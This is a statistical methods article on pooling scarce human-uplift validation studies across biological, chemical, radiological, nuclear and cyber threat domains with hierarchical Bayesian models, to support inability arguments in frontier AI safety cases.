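# Pooling scarce validation studies across threat domains with hierarchical Bayesian models

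## Background: many cheap tests, few expensive studies

Before releasing large AI models, developers test whether the models can help people do serious harm, such as planning a biological attack or breaking into the computers that run a power grid. If a model does badly on these tests, the developer can argue that it is too weak to be dangerous, which is called an inability argument. This is usually part of a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. AI developers have borrowed safety cases from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. *Safety Cases* (2024) states the inability claim in a strong form, that the model could not cause an unacceptable outcome in any realistic setting, even if anyone could download it and remove every restriction.

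In rough outline, a red team (people who play the attacker) lists ways someone could use the model to cause harm. For each one, the team designs a safe task that the model would have to be able to do to give any help with the actual harm. The team then trains the model on worked examples of that task, so that a poor result reflects a lack of ability rather than clumsy prompting. If the model still fails, the team concludes that it could not help with the harm either.

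Testing directly whether an AI model can help cause serious harm would itself be dangerous. Nobody can ask volunteers to make a pathogen and count how many succeed. The safety argument therefore rests on proxies, which are cheap, repeatable tests of the model, such as benchmarks, that stand in for a direct measure of its potential for harm. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl et al., 2024) works through a cyber example, where the risk is that a model raises a technical non-expert to the level of a cybersecurity apprentice at finding and exploiting weaknesses in critical infrastructure. The proxy is a set of capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver has to find a string of characters hidden in a target system. A computer can grade these in seconds. But the proxy is adequate only if failing it implies that the risk is of no concern, and the pass mark has to match what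 people at each skill level can do in practice.

Developers still make such arguments about stronger models, but for higher thresholds. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) reports that, as of mid-2026, Anthropic had put safeguards on Claude Opus 4.8 because the model could plausibly help people with basic technical training towards known biological weapons. Yet Anthropic placed the model below its next threshold, which concerns help for experts and novel weapons. Google DeepMind had likewise placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below its critical level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) risk.

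### Why a low score needs an anchor

Suppose a model answers 30% of the questions on a virology test correctly. An analyst cannot tell from this score alone how many novices would succeed in a laboratory with the model's help. Relating the two requires an anchor study, which is an expensive, realistic study of the outcome that the score is a proxy for, such as a randomised trial of people working with and without the model. Anchor studies usually report uplift, which is how much better people perform with the model than with the tools they would otherwise use. With several anchors, each pairing a benchmark score with an outcome, an analyst can fit the proxy-outcome relation, usually a line with an intercept and a slope that predicts the outcome from the score.

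The relation between test scores and the results of validation studies isn't obvious, so it has to be studied. By early 2025, OpenAI's o3 model outscored 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. That summer, the research group Active Site gave novices in a real laboratory access to models of that generation. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 5.2% of the novices with AI models completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet. On biology tasks done at a computer, however, *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without them.

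In the laboratory trial, the benchmarks overstated the danger. An inability argument fails in the opposite case, when a model scores low but still gives people a real gain, and benchmarks alone cannot rule this out. Goemans and colleagues concede that a lack of reliable data on human uplift makes an inability case less credible. A rough idea of how scores relate to uplift is enough when a model scores close to zero, but the relation matters more as models improve. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) warns in its *Safety case template for ‘inability’ arguments* that confidence in the argument should fall as scores approach the threshold, because the conclusion starts to depend on uncertain judgments about what the test measures and where the threshold belongs.

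### Why anchor studies are scarce

The Active Site trial put 153 people through 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. According to a post on the website of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year to set up. The post's author, who helped to run the trial, thinks the shortage of people who can run such a study well is a bigger obstacle than money. Good benchmarks are also expensive to build; one leading biology benchmark cost about $0.4 million and another $2.9 million, according to the same post. But benchmarks are cheap to reuse, because anyone can run one on the next model in an afternoon.

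Safety rules restrict what an anchor study can measure. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory. They argue that a protocol for novices must avoid hazardous materials and be unable to produce any through a likely mistake, so their volunteers made a harmless protein in bacteria. An anchor study is therefore also a proxy, though a much closer one than a multiple-choice test.

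A long study can also become outdated. Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running, and the organisers added two models partway through, one of them in the final week. A year later, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, reviewed the participants' conversations and notebooks and found that the mid-2025 models had made consequential mistakes that 2026 models no longer make. The trial is still good evidence about the models it tested, but it is weaker evidence about their successors, which a new safety case has to cover.

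A study quick enough to fit the release schedule may be too small to be conclusive. Before releasing its Beam model, the company Reflection ran a small trial in which novices planned the reconstruction of a virus with either Beam or a rival model. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) concludes that neither model gives novices material help, but acknowledges a small sample and a significant outlier, which make the trial weak evidence of no effect. Even a larger trial can be inconclusive if few participants succeed. In the Active Site trial, the risk ratio for the main outcome (the success rate with the models divided by the rate without) was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. That result is consistent with the models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

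The few validation studies that exist are also spread unevenly across threat domains, the areas of possible serious misuse. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) lists nine public evaluations of people attempting harmful tasks with AI models. Six cover only biology, one covers cybersecurity, and none is specifically about radiological or nuclear weapons. Four of the nine give no sample size.

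A line of any slope can pass through a single anchor. Two anchors determine the line exactly but leave no data for estimating the error. With three, an analyst can calculate an ordinary 95% interval for the slope, but it extends 12.7 standard errors either side of the estimate. The multiple falls to 4.3 with four anchors and 2.3 with ten, close to the large-sample value of 1.96. The tested models also need well-separated scores. Models from the same few months tend to score alike, and points clustered at one end of the scale give little information about the slope, however many there are.

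### Three ways to combine the domains

An analyst who has several domains, with at most a handful of anchors in each, can estimate each domain separately, which statisticians call no pooling. Data from other domains then can't distort the estimate. But a domain with three anchors gets an interval too wide to use, a domain with two gets a line with no interval, and a domain with none gets no estimate.

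Complete pooling treats all the studies as if they came from one domain and fits one line to them. The larger sample narrows the interval. But if the true slope is steeper in cyber than elsewhere, the single line will average that difference away, and the result won't show it.

Partial pooling estimates each domain separately but pulls each estimate towards the common mean. An estimate hardly moves if the domain has plenty of precise evidence, but moves a long way if the domain has only one noisy study. This movement is called shrinkage. A hierarchical Bayesian model produces it by describing both how studies scatter within a domain and how domains scatter around their common mean. The method is standard in other sciences. AISI's *HiBayES* applies it to benchmark results, where testers often have few runs and nested groups of tasks, and suggests that the framework might one day predict the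 results of human uplift studies from automated benchmarks.

### The shrinkage formula

The simplest case has one number per domain. Let y be a domain's own estimate and s its standard error. Let μ be the common mean across domains, and let τ be the between-domain standard deviation, which measures how much the true values differ from one domain to another. The partly pooled estimate is

w·y + (1 − w)·μ, where w = τ²/(τ² + s²).

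The weight w comes from combining two pieces of information in proportion to their precision, which is one divided by the variance. The domain's own study has precision 1/s². Membership in the family of domains has precision 1/τ², because the more alike the domains are, the more we can infer about one from the others. The study's share of the total precision is (1/s²)/(1/s² + 1/τ²), which simplifies to w. The combined estimate has standard deviation s·√w, which is always smaller than s.

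In an invented example, we want to estimate how many percentage points a model with a given benchmark score would add to novices' success rate. A single small study in the chemical domain finds a gain of 20 points, with a standard error of 10. Across the other domains, the true gains have a mean of 5 points and a standard deviation of 5. If, for simplicity, we treat that mean and standard deviation as known exactly, the chemical study's weight is w = 25/(25 + 100) = 0.2, and the partly pooled estimate is 0.2 × 20 + 0.8 × 5 = 8 points. The standard deviation of the estimate falls from 10 for the study alone to about 4.5 with pooling.

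Now suppose that a gain above 15 points would count as dangerous. Only τ changes from row to row.

| τ (points) | Weight w on the domain's own study | Partly pooled estimate | Standard deviation | Probability that the gain exceeds 15 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5.0 | 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.01 | 5.1 | 1.0 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 0.20 | 8.0 | 4.5 | 6% |
| 10 | 0.50 | 12.5 | 7.1 | 36% |
| 100 | 0.99 | 19.9 | 10.0 | 69% |

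The domain's own study loses its influence on the estimate as τ approaches 0 (complete pooling), and the common mean loses its influence as τ becomes very large (no pooling). Every row uses the same study of chemical misuse, but the probability of danger ranges from zero to more than two in three. With only three or four domains, the data carry little information about τ, so the analyst's prior for τ can determine the conclusion.

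A domain with no anchor study has no y, so its estimate is the common mean of 5 points, with a standard deviation of τ. At τ = 5, the probability that its gain exceeds 15 points is about 2%, so it looks safer than the one with a worrying study, even though nobody has studied it.

### What the pull rests on

In Bayesian terms, the common mean and its spread supply the prior for the chemical domain, which describes how plausible each value is before anyone looks at that domain's own study. Here the prior centres on 5 points with a standard deviation of 5. Combining it with the study gives the posterior, which describes how plausible each value is once the study is taken into account. The posterior centres on 8 points. A 95% credible interval contains the unknown quantity with 95% probability, given the model, the prior and the data. For the chemical domain it runs from about −1 to 17 points,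 whereas the study alone would have given roughly 0 to 40. In a real trial, Hong and colleagues used partial pooling across tasks to estimate that AI access multiplies success on a typical task by 1.42, with a credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

Using the other domains as a prior for one domain requires exchangeability, the judgement that, before seeing the data, nothing known distinguishes the domains' parameters, so an analyst can treat them as draws from one distribution. The true values may differ, but the analyst must have no reason in advance to expect a particular domain's value to be high or low relative to the others. A practical check is to ask whether an expert would object to swapping the domains' names.

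An expert might well expect threat domains to differ. Romero-Severson and colleagues point out that states can limit nuclear threats by controlling fissile material, whereas in biology the materials are naturally abundant and skill is a main barrier. Chatbot advice supplies skill but not fissile material. Vaccaro and colleagues, who propose predicting uplift from benchmark scores by regression, expect the best predictors for biological risk to differ from those for cyber. However, according to the METR post, many benchmark scores appear highly correlated across domains, and its author takes the biology trial to be informative about many other threats. This is a fair reason to borrow some information across domains, although correlated benchmark scores don't establish that the outcomes are correlated too.

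Few studies compare threat domains directly. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, had non-experts write attack plans in all four CBRN domains and confirmed material uplift only in the radiological one. This is some evidence that domains differ, but it is limited because uplift may exist in the other three domains even though the study did not confirm it. The studies may not be exchangeable either. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) warns against directly comparing uplift estimates from written benchmarks, computer analyses and laboratory work, even within biology.

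If the true gains in the example differ by about 5 points, then 8 is a better estimate than 20, because a study this small is more likely to have reached 20 by overestimating a lower gain by chance. If chemistry is the exception, the same calculation turns a correct warning into a false clearance, the conclusion that a domain is below its harm threshold when it is above it. The credible interval is equally narrow in both cases. Anyone who pools anchor studies across domains, or reviews a safety case that does, therefore has to find out when the added precision rests on evidence that the domains are alike and when it rests on an unchecked assumption of transfer, i.e. that a relation learned in one domain roughly holds in another.

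## Collecting the anchor studies and deciding what may be pooled

Pooling starts with a table of anchor studies, with one row for each AI model in each study. Each row records the threat domain, the task, the participants, the model and its family (one developer's line of related models), the proxy score, the outcome and its standard error, and the date. It should also record the exact set-up, because the same model may help people more with search tools or with its safeguards removed. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends fixing the model version during a trial and treating a single study as evidence about one configuration, not about AI in general.

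The obvious starting point is the review by Vaccaro and colleagues, whose nine evaluations give 13 rows when split by model. Nine of the rows have an uplift ratio, which is people's performance with the model divided by their performance without it. Seven of these come from Anthropic's trials of Claude models. The other two come from a trial by the research organisation RAND, in which 15 teams planned a biological attack, and one by OpenAI, in which 100 people did research tasks relevant to making a biological threat.

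The remaining four rows are marked "not significant" and have no number. An analyst has to leave them out, which probably makes the average of the other rows too high, because all four are null results. Three of the four are also the review's only entries that go beyond biology.

Six more studies add ten rows. *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial that the UK's AISI commissioned from RAND, in which 157 people attempted hacking challenges, half of them with AI models. Another study comes from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, the developer's report on the model's abilities and risks. Biologists with PhDs wrote a protocol for recovering a virus from synthetic DNA, and graders checked it for 18 critical errors, any one of which would guarantee failure. The previous section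 introduced the other four: the computer-based biology study, the Los Alamos pilot, the Active Site laboratory trial and Amazon's study of four domains.

A dash marks an entry that an analyst would still have to find or measure. VCT is the Virology Capabilities Test, the troubleshooting benchmark on which o3 outscored most virologists.

| Source | Domain and task | Participants | Model | Proxy score | Outcome | Standard error (log scale) | Date |
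|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccaro and colleagues | Biology: plan to acquire a weapon | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | Score ratio 2.1 | – | 2025 |
| Same review | Biology: plan to acquire a weapon | 8–10 per group | Claude Opus 4 | – | Score ratio 2.5 | – | May 2025 |
| Same review | Same trial | 8–10 per group | Claude Sonnet 4 | – | Score ratio 1.7 | – | May 2025 |
| Same review | Same trial | 8–10 per group | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | Score ratio 1.5 | – | May 2025 |
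| Same review | Biology: plan an attack (RAND) | 15 teams | Unnamed, from 2023 | – | Score ratio 0.94 | about 0.13, from a p-value | 2024 |
| Same review | Biology: research tasks (OpenAI) | 100 | GPT-4 | – | Score ratio 1.15 | –, but data public | 2024 |
| Same review | Biology: reconstruct a virus | 10, and 11 controls | Claude Opus 4.5 | – | Score ratio 1.97 | – | Nov 2025 |
| Same review | Biology: reconstruct a virus | – | Claude Opus 4 | – | Score ratio 1.82 | – | Nov 2025 |
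| Same review | Biology: reconstruct a virus | – | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | – | Score ratio 1.32 | – | Nov 2025 |
| Anthropic | Biology: virus protocol | 10, and 6 controls | Claude Opus 4.6 | VCT 48.3% | 6.6 critical errors | – | 2026 |
| Anthropic | Same trial | 12, same 6 controls | Claude Mythos Preview | VCT 57.4% | 4.3 critical errors | – | 2026 |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Biology: eight sets of computer tasks | 57 novices | Several | Models' own scores on the tasks | Odds ratio 4.16 | 0.24 | 2026 |
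| Romero-Severson and colleagues | Biology: make a protein in a laboratory | 10 novices | ChatGPT o1 | – | Risk ratio 3.0 | 0.97 | Dec 2025 |
| Hong and colleagues | Biology: core laboratory sequence | 153 novices | Several, mid-2025 | – | Risk ratio 0.79 | 0.61 | 2026 |
| Aguirre and colleagues | Cyber: easiest of three attack chains | 157 | Several, 2025 | – | +18 points (novices), +5 (technical people) | – | May 2026 |
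| Gupta and colleagues | Attack plans in four CBRN domains (four rows) | 120–139 per domain | One pre-release model | – | Material uplift in the radiological domain only | – | July 2026 |

### Finding the missing standard errors

Only 3 of the 23 rows have a usable standard error, meaning one that the source reports or that an analyst can calculate from a published interval or counts. The data on group sizes are also incomplete. Vaccaro and colleagues list the size of Anthropic's May 2025 trial as not provided, and the table's figure comes from the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025).

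Two of the usable standard errors come from 95% intervals. On the log scale, such an interval normally extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, so an analyst takes the logarithms of its two ends and divides the difference by 3.92 to get the standard error. The third comes from counts. If a of n people succeed with the AI model and c of m succeed without it, the standard error of the log risk ratio is √(1/a − 1/n + 1/c − 1/m). At Los Alamos, three of five people succeeded at the first attempt with ChatGPT and one of five without it, which gives √(1/3 − 1/5 + 1/1 − 1/5) = 0.97. The risk ratio of 3 therefore has a 95% interval from about 0.45 to 20.

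When a study doesn't report a standard error, we can sometimes calculate it from a p-value. Gupta and colleagues report p = 0.64 for RAND's attack-planning trial, which puts the estimate 0.47 standard errors from no effect. The estimated ratio was 0.94, and its logarithm is −0.062, so the standard error on the log scale is about 0.13, provided that the ratio and the p-value describe the same comparison. If a study reports only whether its results were significant, we can infer only a range. In Anthropic's May 2025 trial, a ratio of 2.5 was significant and one of 1.7 was not. If the two ratios had similar standard errors on the log scale, and Anthropic used an ordinary 5% test, that standard error was between 0.27 and 0.47.

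All the rows that have a usable standard error, or could get one from a p-value or public data, are about biology. The table therefore contains almost no direct information about τ, the between-domain standard deviation, so most of it will have to come from the prior. In cyber, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks* (2025) uses a Delphi study (a structured survey in which experts can revise their answers) to estimate risk from benchmark scores, and experiments with language models as additional estimators. Such estimates can inform a prior, but they don't belong in the anchor table because nobody observed an outcome.

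Romero-Severson and colleagues would object to reducing their pilot to a ratio. They argue that studies of this kind should record what goes wrong at each step rather than test hypotheses, because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and success is too hard to measure, for a test to mean much. Their results support the point about measurement, since the risk ratio depends on how success is defined. It is 3 at the first attempt, 1.3 if a second attempt counts (four of five people against three of five), and 1.5 if success means that a mass spectrometer confirmed the protein (three against two).

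But this is a better argument against significance testing than against pooling. A hierarchical model can use studies that aren't individually significant, and it gives very little weight to one with a standard error of 0.97. The step-by-step records help in deciding what to pool. Nine of the ten participants completed the first day's work at the first attempt. The groups' results diverged on the second day, when three of five participants succeeded with ChatGPT and one of four succeeded without it.

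### Attaching a proxy score

Vaccaro and colleagues propose a regression of the form U ~ β₁BM₁ + β₂BM₂ + … + βₙBMₙ, where U is the uplift ratio, each BM is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the change in uplift that goes with a one-unit change in that score. Once fitted to past trials, the regression would forecast uplift for a new model version from its benchmark scores. Developers would keep human trials for spot checks and for cases where the forecast crosses a threshold.

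The ratios in the review show how noisy the fit would be. Claude 3.7 Sonnet appears three times, with ratios of 2.1, 1.5 and 1.32. Its benchmark scores are the same each time, so the regression must predict the same ratio for all three. Two trials of this model on what the review describes as the same task differ (2.1 against 1.5) almost as much as two different models do within a single trial (2.5 for Opus 4 against 1.7 for Sonnet 4). Some of this variation is chance, since the groups were tiny. With only nine ratios in total, an analyst can use one or two benchmarks as predictors, but not a long list.

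The slope also depends on the choice of benchmark. Between Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos Preview, critical errors in the virus protocol fell by 2.3. The VCT score rose by 9.1 percentage points, giving a slope of 2.5 fewer errors per ten points. The score on one of Anthropic's long-form virology tasks rose only from 0.79 to 0.81, so the same fall in errors gives a slope of 11.5 fewer errors per ten points. Neither slope is wrong, but averaging them would be meaningless because ten points on one benchmark are not equivalent to ten points on the other.

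Slopes from different domains can't be pooled while they are in different units. Using a separate predictor for each domain, such as a graduate-level biology exam or an exploit-writing test, is sensible for prediction within that domain. But one slope is then per point of the biology exam and the other per point of the exploit-writing test, and nothing justifies pulling one towards the other. The analyst first has to put the scores on a common scale, for example by measuring each in standard deviations across a fixed list of AI models that have taken both tests.

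If developers run trials mainly when the forecast is high, they are also likely to miss cases where the regression underestimates the danger, because a low forecast won't prompt the trial that would expose the mistake. A developer who relies on the forecast therefore needs some trials, chosen in advance, on models with low forecasts.

### Choosing a common outcome scale

The outcomes in the table are ratios of scores, risk ratios, an odds ratio, a difference in percentage points, a count of errors and a set of verdicts, so they must be put on one scale before a model can pool them.

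For tasks that people either complete or don't, let p₁ be the success rate with the model and p₀ the rate without it. The risk ratio is p₁/p₀. The odds of success are p/(1 − p), and the odds ratio is the odds with the model divided by the odds without it. Analysts usually take the logarithm of either ratio, so that doubling and halving are the same distance from zero.

Odds ratios and risk ratios are easy to mix up. Zhang, Knight and colleagues, in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, describe novices with AI models as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio. Accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%, which is a risk ratio of roughly 3.5. The formula for converting an odds ratio (OR) is risk ratio = OR/(1 − p₀ + p₀·OR), where p₀ is the proportion of people who succeed unaided. An odds ratio of 4.16 is therefore a risk ratio of 3.6 when 5% of people succeed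 unaided, but only 1.6 when half of them do. The risk ratio for a given percentage-point difference also depends on the starting rate. The 18-point gain among novices in RAND's cyber trial would be a tenfold increase if the rate rose from 2% to 20%, but less than a 1.5-fold increase if it rose from 40% to 58%. RAND's summary doesn't give the two rates.

Most of Anthropic's figures are ratios of average scores on a rubric, a marking scheme that awards points for parts of a plan. The same score ratio can correspond to different ratios of success rates, so it isn't comparable across tasks in the way that matters here, although Vaccaro and colleagues favour the uplift ratio partly because they think its lack of units makes it comparable. Suppose scores average 30 without the model and 60 with it, with a standard deviation of 15 in both groups and a roughly normal spread. The score ratio is 2,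 but the ratio of success rates depends on how many points a plan needs to work.

| Points needed | Success without the model | Success with it | Ratio of success rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 50% | 98% | 2.0 |
| 45 | 16% | 84% | 5.3 |
| 60 | 2.3% | 50% | 22 |
| 75 | 0.13% | 16% | about 118 |

Vaccaro and colleagues give U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that should worry a safety team. No score ratio in the anchor table reaches 5, but a score ratio of 2 is compatible with a success ratio far above 5. A score ratio also depends on where the marking scheme starts. If graders gave everyone in the example 20 extra points, the ratio would fall from 2 to 1.6 even though nobody's ability had changed. A group can also do better on average without any successes. In Anthropic's latest virus trial, the Mythos Preview group made fewer critical errors than the Opus 4.6 group, but nobody produced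 a complete protocol, so the ratio of success rates would be zero divided by zero.

A zero in the denominator alone also causes trouble, because the ratio is infinite when nobody succeeds unaided and somebody succeeds with the model. Vaccaro and colleagues reasonably treat an infinite ratio as a flag for a new capability, but a regression can't use it. Infinite ratios may also be common in good studies, because Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend tasks that almost nobody in the control group can finish. An analyst should therefore enter the counts of successes and failures instead of the ratio, since a statistical model can use those counts even when one of them is zero.

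For a safety case, the log odds of success is usually the best common scale. It suits counts of successes, and it has no ceiling, whereas a risk ratio can't exceed 2 once half the control group succeeds. The analyst can convert the result back into a success rate at whatever baseline the threat model assumes. Rubric scores should have a separate proxy-outcome relation unless there are data on how scores translate into success.

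### Rows that share people, models or graders

The 23 rows come from only 15 studies, and rows from the same study are not independent. Anthropic compared Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview with a single control group of six people. If those six happened to be weak, both models look more helpful than they are. If scores vary by the same proportion of the average in every group, the two log ratios have a correlation of about 0.65. Their average determines the height of the proxy-outcome line, and their difference determines its slope. An analyst who treats the ratios as independent will make the standard error of the average about a fifth too small and that of the difference about two-thirds too large.

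Shared participants have a similar effect. In the computer-based biology study, ten people without science backgrounds answered all six sets of written and multiple-choice questions (206 questions), sometimes with AI models and sometimes without. Using one row per question set would produce six rows about the same ten people. *Beyond Automation*, a recent trial of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a network), randomised within 20 matched pairs. The dependence within pairs helps, provided that the analyst calculates the standard error from the within-pair differences.

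Graders are harder to deal with because they can connect studies as well as rows. A single pool of 32 experts on terrorism and security graded plans in all four of Amazon's domains, and much the same technical experts graded the radiological and nuclear plans. Graders who avoid the ends of a scale will shrink the apparent gain in every domain they mark. Not telling them which plans had AI help prevents favouritism but doesn't prevent this shrinkage. Anthropic recruited participants for its acquisition trial through two contractors and had the consultancy Deloitte grade the plans. If a company uses the same recruiters and graders in successive trials, its results will resemble each other for reasons unrelated to the models.

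Two rows may also cover the same model. According to Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, they are configurations of a single model, and Fable 5 has extra safeguards that block high-risk work in biology and cybersecurity. Trials of both would provide a lot of evidence about the safeguards, but little more than one trial would about how ability turns into uplift.

A hierarchical model can represent these links with an extra term for each study, panel of graders or AI model. But 23 rows, most without a standard error, can't support many such terms. It is often safer to keep one row per study, or to calculate the covariance from a shared control group by hand and enter it as a known value.

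### Tasks within a domain

Before pooling two groups of studies, an analyst should be able to explain how the AI model helps people in each, and why a higher proxy score should mean more of that help in both. The analyst needs to make this argument separately for tasks, domains and model families, because similarity at one level doesn't imply similarity at another.

The basic reason to pool tasks in the same domain is that they draw on the same knowledge. In the computer-based study, novices went from 5.1% to 27.7% on VCT and from 10.4% to 41.3% on a test about handling human pathogens. Both are troubleshooting tests with several correct options per question, so pooling them is the natural choice.

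In the same study, people with AI models scored 53.4% on a long virology design task and people without them scored 58.2%, a difference that was not significant. Zhang and colleagues suspect this is because they had given everyone the key published paper, so nobody needed help finding it. If they are right, supplying that paper was enough to remove most of the uplift. The participants' instructions had also omitted a section, so graders left out three of the ten criteria for one part of the human answers. The result therefore isn't directly comparable with the scores of models working alone.

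The relation between a model's performance alone and a novice's performance with it also varies by task. On a molecular biology test, the models scored 49.2% alone and novices using them scored 25.3%. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions across many subjects, the best model scored 21.1% alone and novices using models scored 27.8%. A line fitted to these two points would wrongly predict that novices score lower when models score higher alone.

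The largest split within biology is between computer tasks and laboratory tasks. Computer tasks mostly need information, which a chatbot can supply in full. Laboratory tasks also need manual skill and equipment, and the Active Site trial found no gain on its main outcome. An early version of the Los Alamos pilot used a ChatGPT with voice and video, which kept telling volunteers to press a red button that the equipment didn't have, a failure that a written benchmark won't detect. So there is a good case for pooling written tasks together and laboratory tasks together, but a weak one for using written tasks to narrow a laboratory estimate.

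Vaccaro and colleagues want to replace such judgments with a similarity index. Experts rate each task from 0 to 1 on 18 features, which cover thinking skills, subject knowledge, resources and risk. For two tasks with ratings a and b, and a weight w for each feature, the index is

S = Σ(w·a·b) / [Σ(w·a) × Σ(w·b)].

They state that the features, weights and worked values are illustrative. In their example, the proxy task is designing a way to make a harmless protein, and the target task is planning to acquire dual-use biological materials. They report S = 0.78 but not the weights behind it. The published ratings give S = 1.08 with equal weights that add up to one, and S = 0.06 with every weight set to 1. Doubling all the weights halves the index because they appear once in the numerator and twice in the denominator. The index also has no fixed maximum. With equal weights that add up to one,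 the proxy task's similarity to itself is 1.22.

The usual fix is cosine similarity, which divides the dot product of the two rating vectors by their lengths and so can't exceed 1. With equal weights it gives 0.90, but the 14 features about skills, knowledge and resources give 0.99 on their own, and the four about risk give 0.65. Changing the weights can therefore produce almost any result between 0.65 and 0.99.

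The next step converts S into a probability that the proxy is valid, using the curve 1/(1 + e^(−0.75 − 1.59·S)). This gives 88% at S = 0.78, and still gives 68% at S = 0, where the tasks have nothing in common. The appendix also sets a low threshold for validity, a correlation of 0.25 between uplift on the proxy task and uplift on the target. At that correlation, knowing the proxy result reduces the typical prediction error by only 3%. The paper's main text sets a stricter standard, an R² of 0.25, which means a correlation of 0.5 and a reduction of 13%.

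Fitting the curve properly would require a separate correlation for each pair of tasks, which means testing several models on both tasks in every pair. The proposed protocol instead calculates one correlation across all the pairs. The 18 features are still a useful checklist for explaining why two tasks belong together, but the number calculated from them shouldn't be used to set how much the tasks' estimates borrow from each other.

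### Domains

Amazon's study is the only one in the table that used one design across several domains. Gupta and colleagues invited more than 7,000 people and ended up with 527 usable participants. For the chemical, biological and radiological domains, participants needed at least one relevant college course but could not have finished a degree in the field. The nuclear domain had no minimum coursework requirement.

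Each domain had three groups. The crossover group wrote an attack plan on the first day with only the internet, and revised it on the second day with the model. The control group wrote a plan without the model, and the treatment group wrote one with it from the start. Gupta and colleagues compare the treatment group's plans with all the first-day plans written without the model, and call the gain generative uplift. They compare the crossover group's second-day plans with its first-day plans, and call that gain revisionist uplift. No group revised its plans without the model, so some of the revisionist uplift may come from the four extra hours of work.

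Four to six experts graded each plan without knowing whether a model had helped. Technical experts rated the accuracy and completeness of each step, security experts rated the chance of getting caught, and both groups estimated the whole plan's chance of working. A gain counted as material uplift only if it was at least 10% of the scale's range, was statistically significant after a correction for multiple tests, and appeared in both the generative and the revisionist comparison on the same measure.

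| Domain | Model's help rated expert-level | Judged chance of delivery, with the model | Threshold for that chance | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | 11% | 55% | No |
| Biological | 19% | 7% | 26% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | 23% | 7% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | 8% | 17% | No |

After the radiological result, Amazon trained the model to resist those uses, and when retested it no longer exceeded the thresholds. In the chemical domain, the experts saw some improvement in operational planning when people revised their plans, but none in the science. Gupta and colleagues conclude that each domain needs its own evaluation.

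The difference in outcomes counts against complete pooling, but it is weak evidence that the proxy-outcome relation differs. With only one model, each domain has a single point, so its slope can't be estimated. The model's knowledge of radiological topics may have been better, in which case a single line could fit all four domains once the analyst entered a separate proxy score for each. Alternatively, the radiological line could be steeper, or higher at every score. The published results aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

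A significant gain in one domain and a non-significant gain in another do not show that the two gains differ significantly. Judging by the group sizes, generative gains in the chemical and radiological domains would have to differ by more than half a standard deviation of plan scores for an ordinary 5% test to detect the difference. Domain is also confounded with everything else that varied. The nuclear scenario involved a smuggler with $75,000, while the others involved a lone attacker with $7,500, and the participants and technical graders mostly differed between domains too.

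Each figure in the threshold column is the share of known plots that got as far as using a weapon or, for nuclear material, the share of known thefts in which nobody recovered the material. The radiological threshold of 7% is based on three cases out of 42. If 7% were the threshold in every domain, the chemical and nuclear plans would exceed it as well. Material uplift doesn't depend on these thresholds, but an analyst who coded the results as "above" and "below" would be applying four different thresholds.

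Operational steps such as acquiring materials and avoiding the police come up in several of Amazon's scenarios, and an AI model might help with them in much the same way each time. Technical steps such as producing the agent are specific to the domain. An analyst with scores for each step could therefore pool the operational steps heavily across the CBRN domains and the technical steps only a little. Gupta and colleagues found that operational and technical uplift often moved separately, which is a reason to model them separately.

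Cyber is a harder case. Aguirre and colleagues found that AI help was strongest on the first questions of an attack chain, where it got novices started, but at Los Alamos nearly everyone got started without AI help. More importantly, a cyberattack happens entirely on computers, so a model can carry it out as well as explain it, while advice alone can't carry out a laboratory procedure. A relation fitted to biology could therefore miss the point at which a model moves from advising on an attack to carrying it out.

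### Model families

Models from one developer usually share training data, fine-tuning methods and refusal behavior. They therefore tend to have the same strengths and weaknesses, which makes a given benchmark score more likely to mean the same thing from one model to the next. Two public trials by Anthropic give this some support, because the more capable models gave more help in both. The ratios rise from Claude 3.7 Sonnet to Sonnet 4 to Opus 4 in the May 2025 trial, and from 3.7 Sonnet to Opus 4 to Opus 4.5 in the November virus task.

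The next release doesn't fit the pattern. People using Opus 4.6 made 6.6 critical errors on average, against 5.6 for people using the older Opus 4.5. Anthropic notes that the Opus 4.5 group had four days to complete the task and the later groups had three, although everyone had 16 working hours. With ten people per group, the difference could also be due to chance. An analyst who entered both rows without noting the trial conditions would find that a better model gave worse help.

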